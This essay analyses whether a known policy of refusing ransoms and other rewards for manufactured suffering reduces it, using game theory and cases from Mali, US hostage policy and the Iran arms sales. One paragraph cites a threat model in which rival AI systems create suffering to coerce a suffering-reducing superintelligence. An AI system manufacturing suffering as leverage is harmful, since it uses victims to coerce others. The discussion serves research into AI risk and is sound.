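# When a known policy of refusing to reward manufactured suffering reduces it

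## Manufactured suffering and the arithmetic of refusing to reward it

Manufactured suffering is suffering that someone causes, threatens, cultivates or prolongs, in themselves or in others, in a way that draws a reward from a person or body able to end it. Kidnapping for ransom is the familiar example. A refusal policy is a standing rule of giving no reward for such suffering, even when a reward would relieve the case at hand. The usual argument for such a policy is that people stop manufacturing suffering when it isn't rewarded. The United States has long had such a rule for hostage-takers, and economists and game theorists have studied for decades when it makes sense. Much of the dispute is about quantities, because refusal prevents some cases but leaves others without relief, and its effect on total suffering depends on how many there are of each.

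A recent case from Mali shows the difficulty. On 26 September 2025, fighters from JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in West Africa, seized a 78-year-old member of Dubai's ruling family and two business partners, an Iranian and a Pakistani, near the capital, Bamako. According to AFP's *Royal ransoms, a top money-maker for Mali's jihadist kidnappers* (2025), the group first took more than $700,000 for proof that the three were alive, then freed them at the end of October for at least $50 million. The ransom figure is uncertain, and ADF Magazine's *JNIM targets wealthy foreigners for ransoms* (2025) puts it at more than $20 million. AFP could not establish who paid, but three regional sources later told Reuters that the United Arab Emirates had, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post (2026).

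The payment was plainly good for the captives. They were unlikely to be rescued, since foreign armies rarely free hostages in the Sahel and most get out through ransoms and concessions, as two researchers explain in ADF Magazine's *Report shows evolving trend in Sahelian kidnappings* (2026). But by 9 November JNIM had taken three Egyptians, the last on the road between Ségou and Bamako, and Al Manassa's *Al-Qaeda affiliate in Mali demands $5 million for kidnapped Egyptians* (2025) reported the new ransom demand.

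The dates make it hard to show that the first event led to the second, though it looks that way. Héni Nsaibia, an analyst at the conflict monitor ACLED, told AFP that kidnappers had abducted at least 22 foreigners between May and October, against a previous record of 13 in 2022, so the surge was well under way before anyone handed over $50 million. The $5 million demand was also within the usual range for foreigners, which security sources told Reuters is $4 million to $6 million. Kidnappings for ransom overall had been falling, from more than 500 a year in Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger to more than 200 between 2022 and 2024, according to ACLED data in ADF Magazine. If money drew kidnappers towards foreigners in 2025, the long run of ordinary ransoms probably did more to attract them than the single $50 million payment.

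### Manipulators, responders and two ways of judging a payment

The manipulator is whoever produces or threatens the suffering. The responder is whoever could end or ease it by conceding, paying or helping, such as a family, a government, a charity or conceivably an AI system. "Manipulator" is a harsh word for some of the people it covers, and it does not imply a plan. It includes a child who screams without any calculation, having found that nothing else brings a parent into the room.

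A kidnapper threatens suffering and states both his demand and what will happen if nobody meets it. Other manipulators cultivate suffering, meaning that they cause or prolong it because the sight of it brings help. For example, a man who runs a group of child beggars might stop one child's leg from healing because passers-by give more to a child who limps. He threatens nobody and demands nothing. A passer-by who gives may ease the child's evening, but also rewards the man for keeping the leg from healing. Refusing is harder here than with a kidnapper, because there is no negotiation in which to say no, and the giver may not know that the suffering is manufactured.

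In both settings, one can judge a payment at two levels. Act-level evaluation covers only the effects of a single response. In Mali, that means weighing three men's lives and freedom against a sum of money. Policy-level evaluation covers the effects of having a general rule and being known to have it, including the effects on everyone who might take a hostage next year and is watching what happens to this year's hostage-takers.

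The two evaluations can disagree, and the responder meets them at different times. Before any kidnapping, a government would like every would-be kidnapper to be sure that it never pays. Once a kidnapper holds someone valuable enough, the government would rather pay. Economists call such a plan time inconsistent, and *Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003) applies the term to the American pledge never to negotiate with hostage-takers. Despite the pledge, the Reagan administration traded arms for three hostages in 1985 and 1986. Israel, which had taken the same stance, stood ready to exchange prisoners for the schoolchildren held hostage at Maalot in 1974. Whether a responder should keep to a good rule in a case where doing so causes harm is a separate philosophical question that arithmetic can't settle.

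### Extortion, trade and the disputed default

A rule against rewarding manufactured suffering has to distinguish it from ordinary commerce, which also involves paying people to change what they do. Tobias Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* defines trade, extortion and retaliation by comparing their outcomes with a "default option", which he suggests could be whatever a party would have done by simply pursuing its own interests. In trade, both sides end up better off than under the default. In extortion, one side threatens to make the other worse off than under the default unless it gets money, time or some other resource, and carrying out the threat usually leaves the threatener worse off too. Retaliation also leaves both sides worse off, but it responds to something harmful or uncooperative that the other side has already done.

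Judged by payoffs alone, extortion and trade are the same game. A victim who gives in leaves both parties better off than if the threat were carried out, just as a buyer and a seller both gain by agreeing. The only difference is the starting point, which people can dispute. Baumann himself gives the awkward example of countries that punish bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. A pure egoist would by default walk past, so the law threatens to make him worse off unless he gives up his time. This fits the definition of extortion, though hardly anyone would call it that. Baumann suspects that people really care about whether the average person gains or loses from the existence of the practice, and he admits that the lines blur. A commenter under *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, a post that tries to draw a similar boundary, had the same difficulty because the payoff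 tables looked alike.

This matters little when armed men are holding a hostage, but it matters a good deal for cultivated suffering. A beggar who deliberately keeps a leg injury from healing looks the same as one whose injury just hasn't healed, so the responder has to guess what would have happened to the leg if nobody had ever given anything.

The more useful part of Baumann's account for refusal policies is his explanation of why extortion and trade feel so different even though their payoffs match. Paying a baker encourages people to bake, but paying an extortionist encourages people to make threats, perhaps against the same victim, so meeting a $10,000 demand may cost far more than $10,000. He thinks the United States does better never to pay ransoms, but because of American circumstances (the prestige at stake and the many groups watching) rather than on principle. A country with less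 to lose from looking weak might reasonably decide differently.

### When a threat is worth making

In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* Baumann tries to say when extortion works, using an example with two people. Alice and Bob own $10,000 each. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press, and she will press it unless he sends her $1,000. Her prospects depend on three ratios:

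- r₁, what Alice can gain divided by what she can lose: 1,000 / 500 = 2.
- r₂, what giving in costs Bob divided by how much worse off he would be if he refused and she pressed: 1,000 / 9,000, or about 0.11.
- t, the harm to Bob divided by the cost to Alice: 10,000 / 500 = 20.

By this heuristic, extortion works well only if r₁ and t are above 1 and r₂ is below 1. If pressing the button costs Alice $5,000, r₁ falls to 0.2 and she is risking a lot to gain a little. If she demands $9,000, r₂ rises to 9 and Bob may as well refuse and risk the harm. If pressing costs her everything she has, t is 1 and he has little reason to believe she will do it. Ellsberg (1968) discusses this last problem in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the text of a 1959 lecture, observing that threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out is costly or irrational.

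Bob can make the threat less attractive by threatening back. Suppose he has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out her threat would then cost her $2,500, which lowers r₁ to 0.4 and t to 4.4.

Refusal, by contrast, leaves the payoffs unchanged and lowers the chance that Alice gets anything. In a small extension of Baumann's example, Alice always carries out a threat that Bob refuses. She gains $1,000 if Bob gives in, which happens with probability p, and loses $500 if he refuses, so threatening pays when p is above one third. The general threshold is 1/(1 + r₁), and Bob's counterthreat raises it to about 0.71. A responder who can punish can therefore deter threats with a much less convincing refusal, while one who cannot, like most charities and families, has to rely on refusal alone.

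Baumann calls his framework a small first step, and the ratios are rules of thumb that he has not tested on real cases. They do show why an agent that gives suffering overriding weight is especially exposed. Whatever such an agent could hand over counts for almost nothing beside the suffering it could prevent, so r₂ sits close to zero and a cheap threat hurts it enormously. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, raise this about AI: if designers gave a superintelligent system the fallback goal of reducing suffering, rival systems could have an incentive to create large amounts of it in order to coerce the first one. (One proposed remedy is a surrogate goal, a harmless target that draws the threats away.)

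### The manipulator's side

Baumann's ratios describe one threatener and one victim. Judging whether a policy reduces suffering requires looking at many cases, and many of those will involve no explicit threat. The following illustration uses invented numbers.

A manipulator produces suffering when

p·R + B > c

Here R is the reward and p is the manipulator's own estimate of the chance of getting it. B is the side benefit, such as publicity or revenge, that the manipulator gains even if no responder concedes. c is what the manipulator gives up or risks to produce the suffering, including the risk of arrest or death. Unlike Alice, who loses something only if she presses the button, this manipulator bears c up front, for example by having to plan an ambush and guard a hostage.

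Let R be 100, c be 20 and B be zero. The manipulator goes ahead if p is above 0.2, so a refusal policy has to bring the believed chance of reward below one in five. With these values, a responder whom manipulators know to refuse three times out of four deters nobody, because they still expect a reward one time in four.

The threshold for p is (c − B)/R, and modest changes in these values can move it a long way. A side benefit of 10 halves it, to 0.1. A side benefit of 25 takes it below zero, and then no refusal deters, because the side benefit alone exceeds c. Large rewards make deterrence nearly as hard. With R at 1,000 and no side benefit, p has to fall below 0.02. The Malian ransom, if it really was $50 million, was about ten times the usual sum. A kidnapper who thinks a ransom that size could be paid again, and who faces similar costs, will not be deterred by a degree of firmness that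 would have deterred him at $5 million.

Here p is the probability that anybody pays, so one government's refusal lowers it only as far as the manipulator expected that government to pay. When nobody is calculating, as with the screaming child, p is something like how often the behaviour has worked before, so only experience can change it, and an announcement has no effect.

The inequality is a simplified version of a model of hostage-taking that Lapan and Sandler (1988) built in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*. A government first chooses how much to spend on protection, which determines the chance that a hostage mission fails at the start. The terrorists then attack if their expected payoff is positive. Sandler and Arce list the conditions under which a pledge never to negotiate would work in this model. The terrorists must believe the pledge and must gain only from concessions. The government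 must know beforehand what refusing will cost, so no hostage can later turn out to be more valuable than it expected. Protection must also be good enough to make missions fail. Sandler and Arce doubt that any of these conditions holds in practice.

The general idea that manipulators respond to costs and rewards is better supported. After airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, terrorists switched at once from hijacking aircraft to kidnapping people, which is good evidence that the cost, c, matters to them. It is also a reason for caution, because the change in c led them to change methods rather than stop taking hostages.

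B is well above zero for a group like JNIM, and R is also large. Nsaibia, in The Ghana Report's *Kidnapping of foreigners soars in Africa’s lawless Sahel region* (2026), calls ransom "an obvious incentive" but thinks the abductions are more a part of a campaign of economic warfare. Frightening foreign workers away from mines and factories deprives the Malian government of revenue whether or not anyone pays a ransom, and ACLED gives the same explanation for JNIM's choice of targets. JNIM itself described kidnapping the Egyptians as a blow against supporters of the "Russian occupation", according to Gulf News' *Three Egyptians held hostage in Mali, militant group demands $5m ransom* (2025). But such statements are easy to make, and a kidnapper has every reason to present a business as a cause. The Ghana Report also includes an estimate that ransoms may bring in as much as 40 percent of JNIM's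 yearly revenue. Nobody outside the group can say whether B alone exceeds c. It may for an engineer at a Chinese-run mine but not for an elderly sheikh on his farm. If so, a credible refusal to pay would change whom JNIM takes more than whether it takes anyone.

A large side benefit also affects whether an offer counts as extortion. If the side benefit B exceeds c, the manipulator would produce the suffering even without hope of payment. By Baumann's suggested test, the suffering is then the default, and an offer to end it for money counts as trade. This is the right result for a refusal policy, though it sounds perverse when the offer is to free a hostage. Refusing would deter nothing and would leave someone suffering for no gain, unless the money itself would do harm.

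### The responder's side

The cases that would arise if the responder always yielded fall into three groups when the responder refuses. Deterred cases, a share d, never arise. Displaced cases, a share x, still arise, but another responder rewards and relieves them. Unrelieved cases, a share r, arise and nobody ends them. The shares add up to one.

A relieved case costs h in suffering, because even a ransomed hostage has spent weeks as a hostage. An unrelieved case costs a larger amount, H. Constant yielding costs h per case. Refusal costs nothing for the deterred cases, h for the displaced ones and H for the unrelieved ones, so it reduces suffering only if

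x·h + r·H < h

With 100 cases, h = 2 and H = 5, the totals come out like this:

| Policy | Deterred | Displaced | Unrelieved | Total suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yield | – | – | – | 100 × 2 = 200 |
| Refuse, better split | 50 | 20 | 30 | 20 × 2 + 30 × 5 = 190 |
| Refuse, worse split | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 × 2 + 40 × 5 = 240 |

In the better split, the policy deters half of all cases but reduces total suffering by only 5 percent. If ten of those deterred cases instead occur and go unrelieved, the policy increases total suffering by 20 percent.

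Because the shares add up to one, the condition simplifies to

d/r > (H − h)/h

With these numbers the right-hand side is 1.5, so a responder needs at least three deterred cases for every two unrelieved ones. Displaced cases drop out of the calculation because their total burden is the same under either policy, and only who bears it changes. They can still mislead the refuser, who in the better split sees 70 of the 100 cases disappear and may well credit the policy with preventing all 70, when 20 of them have gone to another responder.

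Under the simplified condition, refusal is a reasonable bet when yielding brings little relief, because h is then close to H and a small amount of deterrence is enough. The limping child is arguably such a case, if the money goes to the man who runs the group and the leg stays as it is either way. If captors kill the hostage when refused, H might be 20 instead of 5, and the refuser then needs nine deterred cases for every unrelieved one. People who argue about refusal without saying how much relief the reward would have brought are likely to misunderstand each other.

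### What the count leaves out

The biggest omission is what manipulators do with the money. UN experts who monitor al-Qaeda traced most of the roughly $50 million to JNIM's fighting units across the Sahel, and smaller amounts to al-Qaeda's core leadership and its branch in Yemen. They concluded in an August 2026 report that the funds "played a key role" in financing JNIM's offensive in Mali. They did not explain how they traced the money, and Reuters could not verify their account with the groups concerned. Still, JNIM has 7,000 to 8,000 fighters and can do a lot with a ransom ten times its usual size.

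Suppose that every reward, whoever pays it, funds further harm worth f. Yielding now leads to a total harm of 200 + 100f. Refusing, under the worse of the two splits, leads to 240 + 20f, because the 20 displaced cases also end in payment. Refusing therefore does less harm once f exceeds 0.5, which is only a quarter of the suffering in a relieved case. An armed group at war seems likely to exceed that, and this may be the best argument against paying such a group, stronger than deterrence. It doesn't apply to a distressed relative or a roadside beggar, who spends most of the reward on food and rent.

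The table omits other considerations that weaken the case for refusal. It compares two steady states, but a responder who begins refusing today sees the unrelieved cases first and the deterrence later, once manipulators have noticed. One who gives up halfway will have left suffering unrelieved and deterred little of it. The count also holds the severity of each case fixed. Baumann mentions that a threatener can show commitment by carrying out part of the threat, and a threatener whose target is reluctant to give in has an obvious reason to do that, which would raise H when the policy is in force. The 100 cases also exclude suffering that nobody manufactured, yet a responder who cannot tell the difference will refuse to relieve some of it by mistake.

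### What moves cases between the groups

The shares used so far were arbitrary. One way to generate them is to imagine 100 manipulators whose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 100, with a reward of 100 and no side benefit. Under constant yielding, p is 1 and all of them go ahead. If refusal lowers p to 0.5, everyone whose costs are above 50 drops out. If 20 of the rest find someone else to reward them, the result is the 50/20/30 split with its total of 190. If p falls only to 0.6 and 20 again go elsewhere, the split is 40/20/40 and the total is 240.

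A change in any of the conditions on which refusal depends moves cases from one group to another. If every manipulator has a side benefit of 25 and p stays at 0.5, only 25 cases are deterred and 55 go unrelieved, for a total of 315. Refusal can never deter compulsive distress, which occurs at the same rate whatever reward it brings. Nor can it deter a manipulator who has committed to going ahead before the responder announces anything. If more people elsewhere are willing to reward manufactured suffering, unrelieved cases become displaced ones, which is good for those victims, but p also rises for everybody, so fewer cases are deterred.

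In both splits, the manipulators overestimate their chances. Only 20 of the 50 who go ahead in the better split get anything, and only 20 of the 60 in the worse one. If they had known the true odds, about 45 would have gone ahead. Of those, 20 would have found someone to reward them and 25 would have gone unrelieved, and the total would have been about 165. The responder refuses every time in all three versions, and the difference between 240 and 165 comes entirely from what the manipulators believe.

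## Whether manipulators know the policy and believe it

A refusal policy changes what a manipulator does only if he knows of it, considers it when deciding whether to produce the suffering, and believes the responder will keep to it. Otherwise he goes ahead as though the policy did not exist, and the responder then refuses to relieve suffering that the policy did nothing to prevent.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found the modern study of threats, treated communication as part of any commitment in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A commitment works by changing what the other side expects, so it fails if the message doesn't arrive, even if it firmly binds the person who made it. Being unreachable can even be an advantage, because it is hard to threaten someone who can't receive the threat. A government that has made itself unable to pay ransoms is therefore in a bad position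 if a kidnapper has missed the announcement, because he takes the hostage expecting money that the government cannot give him.

Manipulators also have to learn of the policy before they act. In March 1973 members of Black September, a Palestinian group, took two American diplomats hostage in Khartoum. Their demands included the release of the man who had shot Robert Kennedy. When a reporter asked President Nixon about this, he said of giving in to blackmail that "we cannot do so and we will not do so". According to *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018), the captors heard the remarks on the news and hours later killed both Americans and a Belgian official. Nixon's answer became general American policy. It came too late to help the three men in Khartoum, and could only have deterred later kidnappers who knew of it before they chose a target.

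### The recognition threshold

How many manipulators have to know and believe the policy depends on how much worse an unrelieved case is than a relieved one. Suppose that a share q of them have heard of it, bear it in mind and believe it, that all of these hold back as a result, and that no other responder rewards the rest. Out of 100 cases, 100q never arise and the others go unrelieved at a cost of H each. Yielding every time would cost 100h. Refusal therefore reduces suffering only if

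(1 − q)·H < h, or q > 1 − h/H

With the earlier values of h = 2 and H = 5, this recognition threshold is 60 percent. If captors kill when refused and H is 20, it rises to 90 percent. If yielding brings little relief, so H is only 2.5, it falls to 20 percent.

People can believe the policy to different degrees, and here a manipulator counts as believing it only if he believes it enough to stop. The manipulator in the earlier example expected refusal in most cases but still went ahead with a one-in-four chance of a reward, so he counts as not believing it.

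The shares at each step also multiply. Suppose 80 percent of manipulators hear of the policy, 80 percent of those take it into account, and 80 percent of those believe it. Only 51 percent then remain, and total suffering is higher under refusal (244) than under constant yielding (200). The responder would need about 85 percent at every step to do slightly better than break even. This assumes that everyone who believes the policy stops. If a quarter of believers go ahead anyway for the side benefits, the share who know and believe has to reach 80 percent to break even.

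### Who hears of the policy

Legislators face a similar problem. Defenders of the maxim that ignorance of the law is no excuse say it gives people a reason to learn the law. But a law can guide someone's conduct only if he already knows about it, even though a court can apply it to him either way. *The Ex Ante Function of the Criminal Law* gives the example of a duty to help a person whose life is in danger, which won't move a bystander who doesn't know of it. Refusing a kidnapper who doesn't know the policy teaches it to him, but the hostage suffers as a result.

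A terrorism database at the University of Maryland lists 356 Americans kidnapped between January 1970 and December 2016. Jenkins attributes 18 of these kidnappings, about 5 percent, to remote tribal groups or to individuals, some of them mentally or emotionally impaired, who are unlikely to have understood American policy. The count is rough, but if all the other kidnappers had understood the policy, ignorance alone would not have pushed it below a threshold of 60 percent, or even 90 percent.

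The count is weak evidence, though. Jenkins infers ignorance from what sort of people the kidnappers were, which is little evidence of what the others knew, and in 118 of the cases nobody has identified the perpetrators. The database also contains only kidnappings that happened, so it leaves out anyone the policy deterred. If the policy stopped everybody who knew of it, the remaining kidnappers would all be people who didn't. A low share of ignorant kidnappers would therefore suggest that many of those who went ahead knew about the policy and either disbelieved it or didn't care. Jenkins thinks that indifference is probably the most important reason why the policy might fail.

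When American officials first designed the policy, their main concern was to stop host governments from leaving Washington to deal with kidnappers. They did not design it as a message to the kidnappers. When guerrillas seized the US ambassador to Brazil in 1969, Brazil released 15 prisoners to get him back. Guatemala, the Dominican Republic, Haiti and Mexico also released prisoners in exchange for American diplomats, with tacit American approval. Anyone following the news in Latin America at the time would have learned that seizing an American diplomat was an effective way to free imprisoned comrades.

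Even a clear announcement can be misreported. In June 2015 President Obama confirmed that the government would not pay ransoms and would not prosecute families who did. Some journalists reported that it would "no longer" prosecute them, which implied that he had relaxed the rules. The government had never prosecuted a family for paying a ransom, though it had warned at least two families of hostages in Syria that it might. A kidnapper who followed the story could reasonably have concluded that American money was becoming easier to get.

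Many responders can't announce their policy. A passer-by who decides never to give to child beggars has no way to tell the man who runs them about this decision. The man knows roughly what a limping child brings in each day, and one person's refusal changes that sum too little for him to notice. He responds to the average behaviour of everyone on the street, which no individual passer-by controls.

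### From knowing to deciding

People who know a rule may still not consider it when they act. Someone who knows the penalty for assault may be drunk, furious or showing off to friends when he throws a punch. Kidnappers usually prepare more than that, but they may plan the capture and not what comes after it.

The foreword to Jenkins's study describes such a man, Antonio Savasta, who led the Venice column of the Red Brigades, an Italian terrorist group. He knew how to plan a kidnapping but not how to negotiate a satisfactory end to it, and his default was to murder the hostage. In 1981 his column took Giuseppe Taliercio, a Montedison executive, and killed him after 47 days despite desperate attempts to negotiate. Six months later the same column took an American general, James Dozier, whom Italian commandos rescued on the 42nd day. A responder's policy concerns how a kidnapping ends, so it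 will hardly influence a kidnapper who doesn't think that far ahead when choosing a victim.

The people who capture a hostage may also not be the ones who make the demands. Jenkins reports that in some countries, criminal gangs kidnap whomever they can and sell the hostages to terrorist groups. The gang needs to know only what the buyer will pay. A refusal policy could affect the gang indirectly if it led buyers to offer less for an American than for a Spaniard, but a buyer may want the American for something other than ransom.

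In *‘No Concessions’?*, Gilbert (2019) disputes the view that kidnapping is mostly opportunistic. In dozens of interviews, former members of the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla army, told her that they had planned their kidnappings and chosen their targets selectively. They distinguished "economic retentions", carried out for ransom, from "prisoners of war", whom they held for attention and political concessions. Former fighters have some reason to describe their violence as disciplined, but the two groups of captives did fare differently. Those held for ransom were almost always released after somebody paid, while the prisoners of war faced more violence and died more often. The FARC could evidently take a responder's likely behaviour into account, but this doesn't show how much it considered American policy in particular.

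Gilbert also suggests that the Islamic State knew the policy and made use of it. It asked for several million euros for each of its European hostages but more than $100 million for the American journalists James Foley and Steven Sotloff. She wonders whether it set the American demands impossibly high on purpose, to get attention and recruits instead of cash. If so, its leaders knew of the policy and believed it, and they changed what they did with the hostages because of it.

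### Why a kidnapper might doubt the pledge

Gilbert lists four exceptions that a kidnapper trying to predict what the United States will do would have to consider. The government tends to negotiate when the captor is a state, as it did with Iran over Jason Rezaian, a *Washington Post* reporter. It negotiates for soldiers, and in 2014 it exchanged five Taliban prisoners for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl. It tolerates payment by others, and the FBI reportedly helped one family get a ransom to al-Qaeda through a Pakistani middleman. It also permits ransoms to groups that it has not designated as foreign terrorist organisations. With these exceptions, the government promises only that it will not give its own money to a designated terrorist group for the return of a civilian.

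Jenkins also counts airline hijackings as an exception. Until September 2001, passengers' safety came first, and the standard response to a hijacker who wanted to change the plane's destination was to comply. He explains that each exception has its own history and makes sense to Americans who know it, but outsiders may see the exceptions as inconsistent.

The hijacking of TWA flight 847 in 1985 shows how a no-concessions policy might have looked to other militants. President Reagan responded by declaring that America would never make concessions to terrorists. The hijackers, Shia militants in Lebanon, wanted Israel to release 766 Lebanese prisoners. Israel released some during the negotiations. By Gilbert's account, it released a little under half of the 766 three days after the surviving Americans were freed, while Jenkins puts the releases after the crisis at 700. American and Israeli officials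 denied any connection. The United States had made no concession apart from a promise not to retaliate against Lebanon, so its policy was formally intact. But militants elsewhere would have seen that prisoners were released after hijackers took Americans hostage.

That militant might believe the American pledge and still expect a reward from someone else, which is one reason the evidence on belief is hard to interpret. American officials have offered anecdotes about terrorists who knew of the policy and held back because of it. Jenkins counters with anecdotes about terrorists who believed that rescues and escapes were disguised deals.

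### The hostage game, move by move

Even a kidnapper who ignored all these exceptions and considered only the American government would have good reason to doubt its policy. Lapan and Sandler's 1988 game shows why. The government first chooses its level of protection, and the terrorists then decide whether to attack. An attack either fails or ends with hostages taken, in which case the government concedes or refuses.

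In an example with invented numbers, terrorists lose 10 on every attempt to take a hostage, and 40 percent of attempts fail. A concession is worth 100 to them, and a capture without a concession is worth nothing. The government loses 40 if it concedes, including the embarrassment and the encouragement to others. If it refuses, its loss depends on the hostage. It would lose 20 in three quarters of captures and 90 in the other quarter, which involve hostages such as a minister or a class of schoolchildren. The government pledges in advance that it will never concede.

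One solves the game backward, starting with the government's decision after a capture. With an ordinary hostage, the government compares 20 with 40 and refuses, as it pledged. With a valuable one, it compares 90 with 40 and would rather give in. The terrorists can work this out too, so they put the chance of a concession after a capture at one in four. An attempt is then worth 0.6 × 0.25 × 100 − 10 = 5 to them, and they attack. If they had been certain of refusal, an attempt would have been worth −10 and they would not have attacked.

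The pledge is time inconsistent even though the government did not lie and its values did not change. Once the terrorists hold the schoolchildren, refusing can no longer prevent that capture. Its only remaining benefit is to discourage others, which is included in the 40. The government would have been better off without a choice, so Sandler and Arce say that the policy needs something to remove the government's discretion, such as a constitutional amendment or a heavy penalty for giving in. In this example, any penalty above 50 would be enough.

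Such a device is worth having only if the terrorists know about it. A government that can choose, and faces an attack, loses 15 on average in this example. A government that has bound itself loses nothing if the terrorists know and stay away. But if they don't know and attack anyway, it loses 22.5, because it now has to refuse in the cases where refusing is most expensive. (The terrorists may be binding themselves as well, and it then matters who does so first.)

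The four conditions for a pledge never to negotiate (belief, known losses from refusing, no side benefit and good protection) are not fully separate in this example, because belief depends on knowing the losses. If the government could be sure that the loss from refusing would never exceed 40, it would always refuse and the terrorists would know it. Uncertainty about who the hostage will be therefore undermines belief. Laster (2013), in *Calculating Terror*, a master's thesis on hostage games, similarly argues that the pledge can't be fully credible when the loss from keeping it depends on which hostages the terrorists seize and how many.

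Side benefits can make an attempt worthwhile even when the terrorists are certain of refusal. If publicity makes an unrewarded capture worth 20 instead of nothing, an attempt is worth 0.6 × 20 − 10 = 2. Protection is unnecessary if all the other conditions hold, because an attempt then brings no benefit and is worth −10. It becomes useful when the terrorists doubt that the government will refuse. If they expect a one-in-four chance of a concession, the government can stop the attacks by making more than 60 percent of attempts fail. If they expect a concession every time, it would have to make more than 90 percent fail.

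The example probably understates the government's problem, because it assumes that terrorists take hostages at random. Terrorists who understand the policy will look for hostages valuable enough to make the government break its pledge. If half of their captures are that valuable, an attempt is worth 20 to them instead of 5. The government can guard ministers and schools more closely, but it can't guard everybody whose capture would be unbearable.

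### Reputation

In a single encounter, the government has no reason to refuse when the hostage is valuable enough. If there will be more encounters, giving in has a further drawback, because later kidnappers can learn from it. Sandler and Arce describe an older model of negotiation in which terrorists estimate the likely concession from the government's past concessions. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) provide some statistical support for this sort of learning in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, where they find that terrorists' negotiating successes encouraged more kidnappings.

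It is surprisingly hard to show that a reputation for refusing can work. Laster traces the game theory of hostage-taking to a 1976 model of kidnapping by the economist Reinhard Selten. In 1978, Selten published a puzzle about shops that bears more directly on refusal. A chain store has branches in 20 towns, and in each town in turn a competitor decides whether to open. If it does, the chain can share the market or start a price war, which hurts both of them. The common-sense strategy is to fight the early competitors to frighten off the rest. But in the twentieth town there is nobody left to frighten, so the chain will share. Since everyone knows this, a price war in the nineteenth town can't affect the twentieth, and the chain will share in the nineteenth too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the chain never fights and every competitor opens. Selten accepted the logic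 but still thought that a sensible chain would fight, so he called it a paradox.

David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, offered a solution in 1982. Suppose the competitors think there is a small chance that the chain's owner will fight whatever it costs him. An ordinary owner then has a reason to imitate such a fighter, because sharing even once would show that he isn't one and bring in all the later competitors. In Kreps and Wilson's version, a competitor stays out as long as the chance it assigns to facing a true fighter is greater than bⁿ, where n is the number of towns left, including its own, and b is its gain from entering unopposed divided by the sum of that gain and its loss in a price war. If the gain and the loss are equal, b is one half, and competitors who see a one-in-a-thousand chance of a true fighter stay out until only nine towns are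 left.

The same calculation is less encouraging when applied to kidnappers instead of competitors, because a ransom may be many times the loss from a failed attempt. If the gain is nine times the loss, b is 0.9, and the same suspicion stops deterring kidnappers when 65 potential kidnappers are still to come. With a larger ransom, deterrence requires either more potential kidnappers still to come or a stronger initial suspicion that the government would let a hostage die.

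Many responders lack a long future in which to benefit from refusing. A family usually meets a kidnapper only once, so it has no reputation to protect and a strong reason to pay. An American president has at most eight years in office, and the benefit of refusing in the final year goes to a successor. Governments and charities last longer, but the people who make their decisions are replaced over time.

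Building a reputation for refusal also adds suffering at first. Take 100 would-be manipulators a year, with h = 2 and H = 5 as before, and suppose that nobody believes the policy at the start but each year of refusal convinces another 20. Refusal then produces suffering of 500 in the first year, then 400, 300, 200, 100 and zero from the sixth year on, while constant yielding produces 200 every year. Total suffering under refusal falls below the total under yielding only in the eighth year. If the responder gives up the policy after three years, the total by then is 1,200 instead of 600, and the manipulators have learned that persistence works.

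None of this happens unless later manipulators can see the earlier refusals, which are often hard to see. Gilbert argues that governments should keep hostage cases quiet because publicity raises the price. Georges Malbrunot, a former French hostage she cites, recalled that several of his captors were ready to release him and a colleague until others saw mass protests in France and decided to hold out for a big ransom. Keeping quiet is a sensible way to lower R in the case at hand, but a government that does this and then refuses leaves little public evidence of the refusal.

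Some refusals would prove little even if everybody saw them. In Laster's two-period game, a terrorist is either a kidnapper, who takes hostages only if he expects a ransom, or a killer, who always takes hostages and kills them even if the government meets his demands. A strong government never bargains. A weak one bargains with kidnappers but not with killers, because paying a killer saves nobody, so a refusal to pay a known killer doesn't distinguish a strong government from a weak one. Ordinary kidnappers may therefore have learned less from American firmness towards the Islamic State than one would think.

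In theory, kidnappers who carry on despite a pledge need not be irrational. Nax (2008), in *Modeling Hostage Taking*, whose model Laster extends, argues that calling them irrational is largely unwarranted. They may have judged the pledge correctly. Laster cautions that research on these games is not yet advanced enough to guide policy, which seems right, since the results depend heavily on which types of government and terrorist the modeller allows.

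### Secret concessions and the arms sales to Iran

A government that publicly refuses to make concessions can still try to free its hostages by conceding in secret. American officials considered this as early as 1970, when guerrillas in Uruguay held Dan Mitrione, an American adviser. According to Jenkins, the officials discussed a ransom thinly disguised as a reward for information, but the guerrillas killed Mitrione ten days after kidnapping him.

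Months after the president's pledge over TWA 847, the Reagan administration was secretly selling arms to Iran and expecting Iran to use its influence over the Shia groups in Lebanon that held Americans. Three hostages came home during the trade, including Father Lawrence Jenco, who ran Catholic Relief Services in Lebanon and had been a captive for 18 months. The captors did not get what they had wanted, the release of comrades imprisoned in Kuwait, because the reward went to their patron. As the arms arrived and individual hostages went free, kidnappers in Lebanon also took more people, which gave them what Jenkins calls a "bank account" of hostages to trade. The sales became public in late 1986 and caused a scandal. It grew when people learned that the administration had used profits from the sales to fund the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, which Congress had expressly prohibited.

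The earlier arithmetic shows why secrecy is attractive. In the better of the two splits, with 50 cases deterred and 30 unrelieved, total suffering was 190. If the responder secretly relieves those 30 and the 50 stay deterred, the total falls to 100. Each deterred manipulator who finds out and returns adds 2, so on this count secret relief beats honest refusal unless at least 45 of the 50 return. If every reward also funds further harm of 1, the return of 20 is enough to cancel the advantage.

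So it matters a great deal who finds out about a concession. It may be hidden from voters and allies, but the captors know that they have released a hostage and have some idea why, and they are the people best placed to take another. A concession to a lone kidnapper who retires on the money might stay hidden and do little damage. Conditions in Lebanon were about the worst for a secret concession, because the other side consisted of standing organisations with a state behind them, more hostages in hand and easy access to new ones.

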